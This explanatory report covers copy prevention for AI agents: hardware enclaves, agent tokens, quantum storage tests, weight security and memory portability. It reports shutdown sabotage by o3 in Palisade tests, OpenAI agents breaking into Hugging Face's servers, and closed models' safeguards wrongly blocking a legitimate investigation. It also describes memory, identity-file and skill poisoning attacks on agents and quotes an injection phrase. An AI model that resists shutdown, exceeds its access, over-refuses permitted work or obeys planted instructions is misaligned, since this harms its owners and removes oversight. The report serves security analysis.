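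UnikaNodes says its product works the same way on Mac, Windows and Linux computers. A Mac's secure enclave can hold a key, but the agent itself runs on the main processor. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* examines Darkbloom, another project that runs AI models on Macs. It finds that Darkbloom relies on the operating system for isolation and lacks the memory encryption of a server TEE, and it compares the protection to that of a hardened Linux container.

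The company also promises automatic revocation, but it says everything runs locally, without the cloud, so an offline copy would have to cancel its own license. The protection starts when the customer registers the hardware and can't cover copies made earlier. Only the company's word supports the claim, because UnikaNodes doesn't say exactly which attackers the protection is meant to stop and cites no outside test. A more defensible description would be "harder to run on another computer."

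### Selling an agent as a token

*ERC-7857* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a proposed Ethereum standard for buying and selling agents. Each agent gets a *non-fungible token* (NFT), a blockchain entry that records who owns the agent. The standard adds private data to the token, such as the agent's model, memory or instructions, and a way to transfer that data along with ownership.

*Agentic ID Overview*, published by 0G, the blockchain company behind the standard, describes the sale of an agent. An outside service encrypts the agent's data with a new key, stores the result, and then encrypts the key so that only the buyer can read it. A program on the blockchain checks several proofs, including proof that the data matches and that the buyer has acknowledged receipt, and records the new owner.

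Re-encrypting an agent's file for a buyer does not disable the old file or the old key, so a seller who kept both can still decrypt the same agent. The company BlockEden.xyz (2026) says that "previous owners lose the ability to decrypt", but this is true only of the newly encrypted file, and only if the seller never had the new key.

The transfer service can use either a trusted execution environment (TEE) or a zero-knowledge proof. With a TEE, the service generates the new key. In the zero-knowledge version, according to 0G, the sender supplies both the old and the new key. 0G advises receivers to change keys afterward, because until they do, the sender can also decrypt the new file.

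In AgentDeed, a small project based on the standard, the seller first chooses a model file on their own computer and encrypts it in the browser. The seller therefore has the unencrypted model before the protection begins, and nothing in the process can show that they have deleted it. This undermines the project's claim that the seller "physically cannot exfiltrate the model after sale".

ERC-7857 protects the agent's data from strangers who read the blockchain or the storage network. It also provides a single shared record of the official owner, so services could refuse to deal with anyone else. Customers can use an agent without seeing its data if it runs in a sealed environment. A customer who later buys and resells the agent without ever receiving the raw data has no copy to keep, but the original creator may still have one.

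The standard includes a function called clone, which creates a second token with the same data, so it doesn't aim to make agents impossible to clone.

### Proofs of No Intrusion

If data is stored in a quantum state, a thief can't take a usable copy and leave the original intact. Goyal and Raizes used this to design *Proofs of No Intrusion*, which let a server with a quantum computer convince a client with an ordinary one that nobody has stolen the client's data. Earlier methods either required the client to have quantum equipment or destroyed the data. The new method leaves the data readable, so the client can repeat the test.

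The scheme uses the same kind of secret lists as a quantum signing token. In the four-qubit token described earlier, list A was {0000, 1010, 0111, 1101}, and its partner was B. The client now shifts A by flipping the last bit of every string, and the server stores a superposition of the result:

{0001, 1011, 0110, 1100}

The client shifts B by another secret amount and uses that amount to scramble the message. Reading the message requires a string from the shifted B, and the server must use the shifted A to pass the test. As with the signing token, nobody can extract a string from both lists.

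A test works like this:

1. The client picks a larger list that contains all of A, such as T = {0000, 1010, 0111, 1101, 0010, 1000, 0101, 1111}. Using homomorphic encryption, it instructs the server to prepare a second superposition of the strings in T, shifted by an amount that only the client knows, say 0100. The server can do this without learning T.
2. The server compares the stored state with the new one, writing a 1 wherever their strings differ, and measures the result. Suppose it gets 1000. It sends this to the client.
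3. The client undoes the shift of 0100, which gives 1100, and checks that this is a string from T with its last bit flipped. It is, so the server passes.

Because T contains A, every string in the stored list leads to the same set of possible results. The measurement therefore doesn't reveal which string the server used, and the stored superposition survives. The test changes the shift of B, but the client knows by how much and sends the server an encrypted correction. With four qubits, a server could pass half the time by guessing, so a real version would use many more.

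The security proof covers a dishonest storage company that splits what it has with a thief. The probability that the company passes the next test and the thief also recovers the message is negligible, even if the thief later gets the decryption key and unlimited computing power. The proof assumes that the company has limited computing power and that the fully homomorphic encryption resists quantum computers. The hardness of learning with errors (LWE) is a sufficient assumption. The proof shows that the thief can't recover a whole random message, but it doesn't rule out the thief learning a single bit about it.

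Similar tests exist for quantum decryption keys and signing tokens, so an agent's owner could check that the agent still has its tokens without using them up. These tests also need indistinguishability obfuscation, which is far from practical.

Passing a test doesn't guarantee anything about the future, since the company could hand the quantum state to a thief a minute later. It also doesn't guarantee that the data is still readable. A server could destroy the message by measuring its stored state, yet pass every later test by keeping the resulting string from the shifted A.

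The method can't be extended to ordinary files, because a server could copy the file first and answer every test from the original. It also can't rule out copies made before the client puts the data into quantum form or after someone decrypts it, so it could at most protect an archive that the agent isn't using. Even for an archive, monthly tests would need qubits that last for months, far longer than today's do.

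## What copy prevention protects, and what it costs

Even if an owner can't prove that no copy of an agent exists, they can still work out how much harm a copy would do. The harm depends on what the person holding the copy wants to do with it, because each of the four properties stops some attacks but not others.

### Five uses for a stolen copy

The table assumes that each property covers the relevant part of the agent's state and holds against the attacker in question.

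| Attack | Non-exportable | Unclonable | Single-instance | Exclusive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posing as the agent with a stolen credential | yes | no | partly | yes |
| Reading private memories | yes | no | no | yes |
| Rehearsing attacks on a private copy | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Using one authority twice | no | yes | yes | no |
| Running stolen model weights | yes | partly | no | yes |

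Exclusive control does well because, by definition, no outsider has the secret. It is a goal, and the owner still needs a non-exportable key or ordinary good security to achieve it.

A thief needs only an agent's credentials to pose as it. A single-instance rule helps if services recognize the real agent, but a thief who acts first may take its place. A thief could also steal an unclonable credential, or an analog chip that holds the only copy of an agent's weights, but the owner would then find it missing.

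A thief has to read private memories only once, so it doesn't help that services refuse to deal with the copied agent.

Rehearsal is a less familiar threat. Someone who wants to trick an agent into sending money normally has to try messages on the real agent, and each failure may alert its owner. With a copy, the attacker can try ten thousand wordings in private, reset the copy after each one, and send the real agent only the wording that worked. The stolen memory also shows which payments are routine and whom the agent trusts. Single-instance rules don't prevent rehearsal, because a private copy doesn't need any service to accept it. An unclonable agent is safe from it, because a thief who takes the only instance has no other instance to trick.

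A rehearsed attack can still fail because models vary their answers and the real agent's memory keeps changing after the theft. If the copy uses a rented model, the provider also receives every attempt and may notice the pattern. An attacker could avoid this by rehearsing on a downloaded model, but the copy would then be less faithful. Companies have trouble seeing how people use models on their own hardware, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Attackers can also rehearse without stealing anything by installing OpenClaw themselves and inventing a plausible memory.

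Preventing an authority from being used twice is a different problem, because the owner may be the one who cheats. Exclusive control doesn't stop the owner from reusing it. Non-exportability doesn't either, because the operator can open the same sealed state twice. An unclonable token prevents reuse only if each token can be used only once.

### Stolen weights

A thief who has a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. The American research organization RAND studied how to prevent such theft in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), drawing largely on interviews with security and AI experts. It listed 38 methods of attack, including unpatched software, bribery and armed break-ins. The reward for theft is large because running a model costs far less than training it. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimated that running such a model cost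 less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

One of the 38 methods is to find an extra copy with weaker protection, such as one that a researcher has left on an ordinary server. A company that serves millions of customers can't keep just one copy, however. RAND therefore recommends storing the weights in few places, tracking every copy and making all of them hard to export. Its measures form five levels, each of which includes those below it. These are the top four:

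| Level | Whom it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Keep weights only on servers and monitor every copy |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees | Let staff use weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Limit outgoing data in hardware, and protect weights in use with a TEE |
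| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep weights on an isolated network, except those serving customers, and allow no way to recover a lost key |

RAND said in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable. Its experts agreed on the lower levels but not on the upper ones. Some thought weights couldn't be secure unless a few dozen people or fewer had access, while others considered that unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about whether limits on outgoing data work.

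According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level 3, which leaves them vulnerable to spies from capable states. The Israeli news site ynet notes that the report gave no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models, though a theft might leave no trace. Anthropic said that to strengthen security it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of its development computers.

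The same barriers would help stop a model from copying its own weights out of its developer's control, which some safety researchers consider a real risk.

Protecting the weights doesn't protect the knowledge of how to make them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for RAND in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance. No chip can prevent an employee from giving away such a method in a conversation.

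### Attacks that don't need a copy

Many attackers can get what they want by using an agent or model normally, without stealing its weights. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Because Claude runs on a system that Anthropic oversees, the company could ban the accounts and report them, as CBS News notes. Keeping weights non-exportable doesn't prevent this kind of misuse, but it gives the company a chance to notice and stop it.

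An attacker can also plant false information or instructions in an agent's memory, which is called *memory poisoning*. The blog post *From Persistent to Ephemeral* describes how researchers at Tel Aviv University did this to Google's Gemini through a calendar invitation. When the user asked for a summary of the day's appointments, Gemini read instructions hidden in the invitation. Days later, when the user said "thank you", Gemini followed the instructions and switched on devices in the user's home.

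*Your Agent, Their Asset*, published in April 2026, measured how well poisoning works on OpenClaw. The researchers ran a live agent on a Mac Mini and connected it to Gmail, local files and the payment service Stripe in test mode. They chose 12 harmful outcomes, such as refunding recent customers, emailing the owner's passport scan to a stranger and deleting the agent's own workspace.

Most attacks had two steps, in separate sessions. The attacker first planted something in the agent's files, and a later request triggered the harm. The researchers poisoned one of three things at a time:

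- In the memory, they recorded a false habit of issuing refunds. When someone later asked for "the usual refund pass", the agent refunded customers without checking.
- In the identity files, they listed an attacker's web address as the owner's backup location. When someone asked the agent to back up its settings, it uploaded its credentials there.
- Among the skills, they installed a tool for looking up internet addresses. It worked, but its script also deleted the agent's workspace in the background.

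They tested each of four models on 88 cases, five times each, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. The table gives the success rates:

| What the attacker poisoned | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Memory | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% | 74.4% |
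| Identity files | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 64.3% |
| A skill | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 68.3% |

The developers have since released newer models, which may resist better, but a model can't reject a script for its contents without reading it. Opus 4.6 followed harmful written instructions in a skill only 3.3% of the time, yet harmful scripts succeeded every time. GPT-5.4 sometimes read the scripts and refused to run them, and the scripts succeeded 77.1% of the time.

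The researchers sent their messages through Telegram, a channel that owners also use to talk to the agent. The study therefore shows what happens once a malicious message gets through, but provides much less evidence about how easily a stranger could send one. It also covers only one kind of agent.

On Sonnet 4.5, a safety checklist that the agent consulted before acting cut the success rate of memory poisoning to 17.5% and identity poisoning to 9.2%, but skill poisoning still worked 63.8% of the time. Telling the agents to wait for the owner's approval before editing their memory or identity files reduced the share of malicious edits that got through from 87.0% to 5.0%, but none of the four models then made more than 13.2% of the legitimate edits.

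None of the four properties would have prevented these attacks. Sealing a memory file protects the false entries along with the true ones, and a registry will still list a poisoned agent as the authorized instance. The owner's best remedy is often to restore a copy made before the poisoning.

### What an owner gives up

Preventing copies makes that remedy harder to use. An owner can still back up a sealed file in encrypted form and restore it after an accidental deletion, as long as the same chip still works. But an agent that checks a hardware counter to prevent rollback will reject the backup as outdated. An unclonable state can't be backed up at all.

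Hardware failure can be a bigger problem than theft. Suppose an owner expects a 1% chance each year that a thief will take the agent's memory and a 3% chance that the chip will fail. Sealing the memory to that chip without a recovery key removes most of the theft risk, but the memory is lost for good if the chip fails. A hospital might accept that because a leak would be worse than a loss, but most owners of a personal assistant probably wouldn't. The owner can register a second chip or keep a recovery key offline, but either one gives a thief another target.

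Investigating a break-in also becomes harder. Investigators usually copy a machine's disk and memory and work on the copy, so that the original stays intact as evidence. If an agent has started issuing refunds, they can compare its memory with last week's backup. They can also start two copies, remove a suspicious entry from one, and send both the same request to see whether the entry caused the refunds. A TEE that hides the agent's memory from the machine's operator also hides it from the operator's security staff. Unless the designers have provided another way to read the memory, the staff can only question the agent. Questioning may change the agent's memory, and the answers may be false if someone has poisoned that memory.

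Testing an agent also requires copying it. The OpenClaw researchers ran 440 tests on each model, using software that backed up and restored the agent's workspace. If the agent had been impossible to copy, the first script that deleted its workspace would have ended the experiment. An owner could test a new agent with invented memories instead, but it might not fail in the same way as the real one.

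Sealing also ties the owner to a vendor. If a chip maker discontinues a product or ships a flaw, as AMD did with its Milan processors, the owner needs a prearranged way to move the agent elsewhere. Rented models create a similar dependence. When OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models such as Claude Opus. CBS News reports that the models' safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models to help.

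A model might behave differently if it is told that it is the only copy. *How to Count AIs* cites 2025 experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. When prompts added that the computer held the only copy of the model and that the model would never run again after being shut down, models that already resisted shutdown did so more often. The increase was comparatively small but consistent. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because of the risks of such behavior. These tests involved older models, but they suggest that a backup could make some agents safer to switch off.

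Most of these drawbacks come from making state non-exportable or unclonable. Exclusive control still allows private backups and test copies. Under a single-instance rule, the owner can store data anywhere, but the agent can't act if the service that recognizes it is offline.

### The case for portable memory

Other people want an agent's memory to be easier to move. In March 2026, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI held a workshop on the subject with the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and AWS. The institute's report, *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), argues that good reasoning is becoming abundant, so an assistant's value will increasingly depend on what it knows about its user. A company that holds this knowledge can make it hard for the user to leave. Schools and clinics could end up renting access to information about their own students and patients.

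The law partly supports this view. Article 20 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right to receive their personal data in a machine-readable form and send it to another company. This right covers data the person provided, so a company might argue it doesn't cover an agent's own conclusions about its user. California's privacy law, the CCPA, also includes a right to portability. Stanford HAI says the technology to make these rights meaningful doesn't yet exist at scale.

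*Portable Agent Memory* (Ravindran, 2026) proposes a format for transferring an agent's memory, including events, facts, skills, current tasks and identity. Each entry includes a hash of its contents and links to the entries it came from, and the owner signs the whole collection. The receiving agent checks the signature, selects what is relevant and marks the text as information so that its model won't treat it as instructions. Owners can choose to share only part of the memory.

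In a small trial with Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini, Ravindran scored how well a new agent could continue an old one's tasks. Agents given the old agent's memory scored 0.83 to 0.92, and those without it scored 0.28 to 0.45. Being able to transfer memory helps someone who wants to change providers, but a thief would get much the same benefit from loading a stolen memory into another company's model.

Poisoned memories can move too. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the memory since the owner signed it, but the owner may have unknowingly signed a false entry. Ravindran's software neutralizes known attack phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions" and sets aside commands that appear among facts. The false refund habit in the OpenClaw study would probably get past these checks, because it reads like an ordinary fact.

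If only the owner can export an agent's memory, the owner can move it and still have some protection from theft. The export function then becomes the obvious target, because a thief who passes as the owner can take everything at once. Stanford HAI prefers to avoid bulk exports. It proposes keeping the memory in one store that the user controls and giving each application only the entries it needs for a task. A tutoring program might see a student's math results but no other grades. The user can withdraw permission later, but that doesn't erase what an application has already read and saved.

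In *Infrastructure for Valuable, Tradable, and Verifiable Agent Memory*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose a market for agents' memories, where sellers prove that a memory is authentic and that real computing work went into it. A buyer could avoid repeating that work. But sellers can keep a copy and sell it again, so buyers shouldn't pay extra for exclusive knowledge.

### Who answers for a copy

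If an agent can have many copies, a victim may not know which one caused the harm or whom to sue. *How to Count AIs*, by the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, begins with the question "Which AI Did It?" and separates two tasks.

*Thin identification* connects an AI's action to the human behind it, much as banks have to know who owns an account. *Thick identification* picks out the AI agent itself, as a lasting unit with consistent goals. Arbel and his colleagues think the law will need both, because owners can't monitor every decision their agents make. They argue that punishing an owner who took reasonable care won't prevent much harm, but an agent that pursues goals will avoid actions that would make it lose the resources it needs.

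An *A-corp* is a proposed legal entity that humans own and AI agents run. It can own property, sign contracts and be sued. A managing agent holds its master key and issues tokens that give other agents limited permissions. For example, one copy might be allowed to inspect a network's settings while another can spend up to $100. A bank checks the token and doesn't need to know how many copies exist or whether two of them are the same agent. After an incident, investigators can trace the token back to the A-corp and its human owner.

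Thin identification therefore works with any number of copies, but it depends on control of the keys. The law would treat whatever an agent does with the A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own act. If a thief copied the master key, the thief's contracts would look like the A-corp's. Storing the key in a chip that won't release it would be a sensible precaution, even though the agents that use the key can be copied freely.

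Thick identification doesn't require a unique physical agent either, because it depends on goals. If seventeen copies share a goal and use the same A-corp's money, a fine affects all of them. But if each copy cares only about its own success, the managing agent has a reason to give the others less authority.

The proposal can handle copies whether or not they care about one another, but only if they all belong to the same A-corp. A court could empty the A-corp's account while a copy outside it pursued the same goal with someone else's money. Arbel and his colleagues expect that governments will eventually have to require registration. Banks and cloud companies could then refuse to serve unregistered agents, which would limit what outside copies could do but wouldn't stop anyone from making them. The proposal also assumes that agents will respond sensibly to losing money, which nobody has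 tested in a real legal system.

### Designing for an agent that someone will copy

An owner can also try to make a stolen copy less useful, assuming that a thief will eventually copy everything the agent stores. *From Persistent to Ephemeral* proposes giving an agent new credentials for every job. In its example, a credential lets the agent sign documents and read a calendar for 30 minutes, unless the owner cancels it sooner.

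A separate program, the orchestrator, keeps the owner's long-term logins. To change something on the software site GitHub, the agent sends a request to the orchestrator, which checks the agent's credential and the rules before adding the owner's login. The agent never receives that login, so it can't leak it.

A thief can still use a credential until it expires, and half an hour may be enough to empty an account. So the design also needs limits that outside services enforce, such as fencing or the separate bank account with €100 in it.

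The owner should also store as little memory as possible. The agent can look up an appointment in the calendar instead of keeping its own summary, and it can delete old logs. Storing less is the only part of the design that protects private messages from a thief who has copied the files. It also makes the agent less useful, because people want it to remember them.

The design also creates new weak points. A thief who breaks into the orchestrator gets the owner's long-term logins, so it makes sense to keep the orchestrator's keys in a security chip. Before issuing a credential, the orchestrator checks attestation evidence that the right software is running. TEE.fail showed in 2025 that such evidence can be forged, although the post says it "can't be replicated". Mark Novak, a reader of the post, pointed out that agents can't work when the service that checks the evidence is offline. He suggested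 that the service would probably need to be available 99.9999% of the time, which allows about 32 seconds of downtime a year.

### The OpenClaw theft under each design

In the February 2026 theft, the agent's owner lost a gateway token, a device key and the agent's persona and memory files. The owner could have kept the device key in a TPM and stored the other files encrypted, with the agent decrypting them only in its working memory. Alternatively, the owner could have assumed that someone would copy the agent and used short-lived credentials, spending limits and a small memory.

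| Possible loss | With copy prevention | With a design that assumes copying |
|---|---|---|
| A thief connects to the agent with the gateway token | Prevented, because the stolen file is encrypted | Possible until the token expires |
| A thief signs as the owner's device | Prevented once the malware is gone | Possible until the key expires or the owner cancels it |
| A thief reads private messages and logs | Prevented, because the stolen files are encrypted | Not prevented, but there is less to read |
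| A thief starts a copy with the same persona | Prevented | Possible, but the copy soon has no authority |
| A thief rehearses attacks on that copy | Prevented, unless the thief builds an imitation | Possible, with less information about the owner |
| Malware spends money through the real agent | Not prevented | Limited to the amount in the account |
| The owner's computer fails | The agent is lost without a recovery key or second chip | The owner restores a backup |

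Copy prevention does better against the actual theft, because the Vidar malware would have taken encrypted files it couldn't read. Malware written to target agents could still copy the text while the agent was using it.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a theft however the thief got in, and they expire even if the owner never learns of it. That matters with infostealers, because a criminal may sell the stolen files long before the victim notices. But the thief would still have any messages and calendar entries the agent had stored.

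The owner can combine these designs. They can encrypt the memory files with a key that the TPM protects and keep a recovery key on paper in a drawer. The agent can use credentials that expire after half an hour, and the bank can cap its spending at €100. Until the owner removed it, malware on the computer could still read what the agent was working on and misuse the agent's current permissions. A burglar could take the recovery key but would also need a copy of the files.
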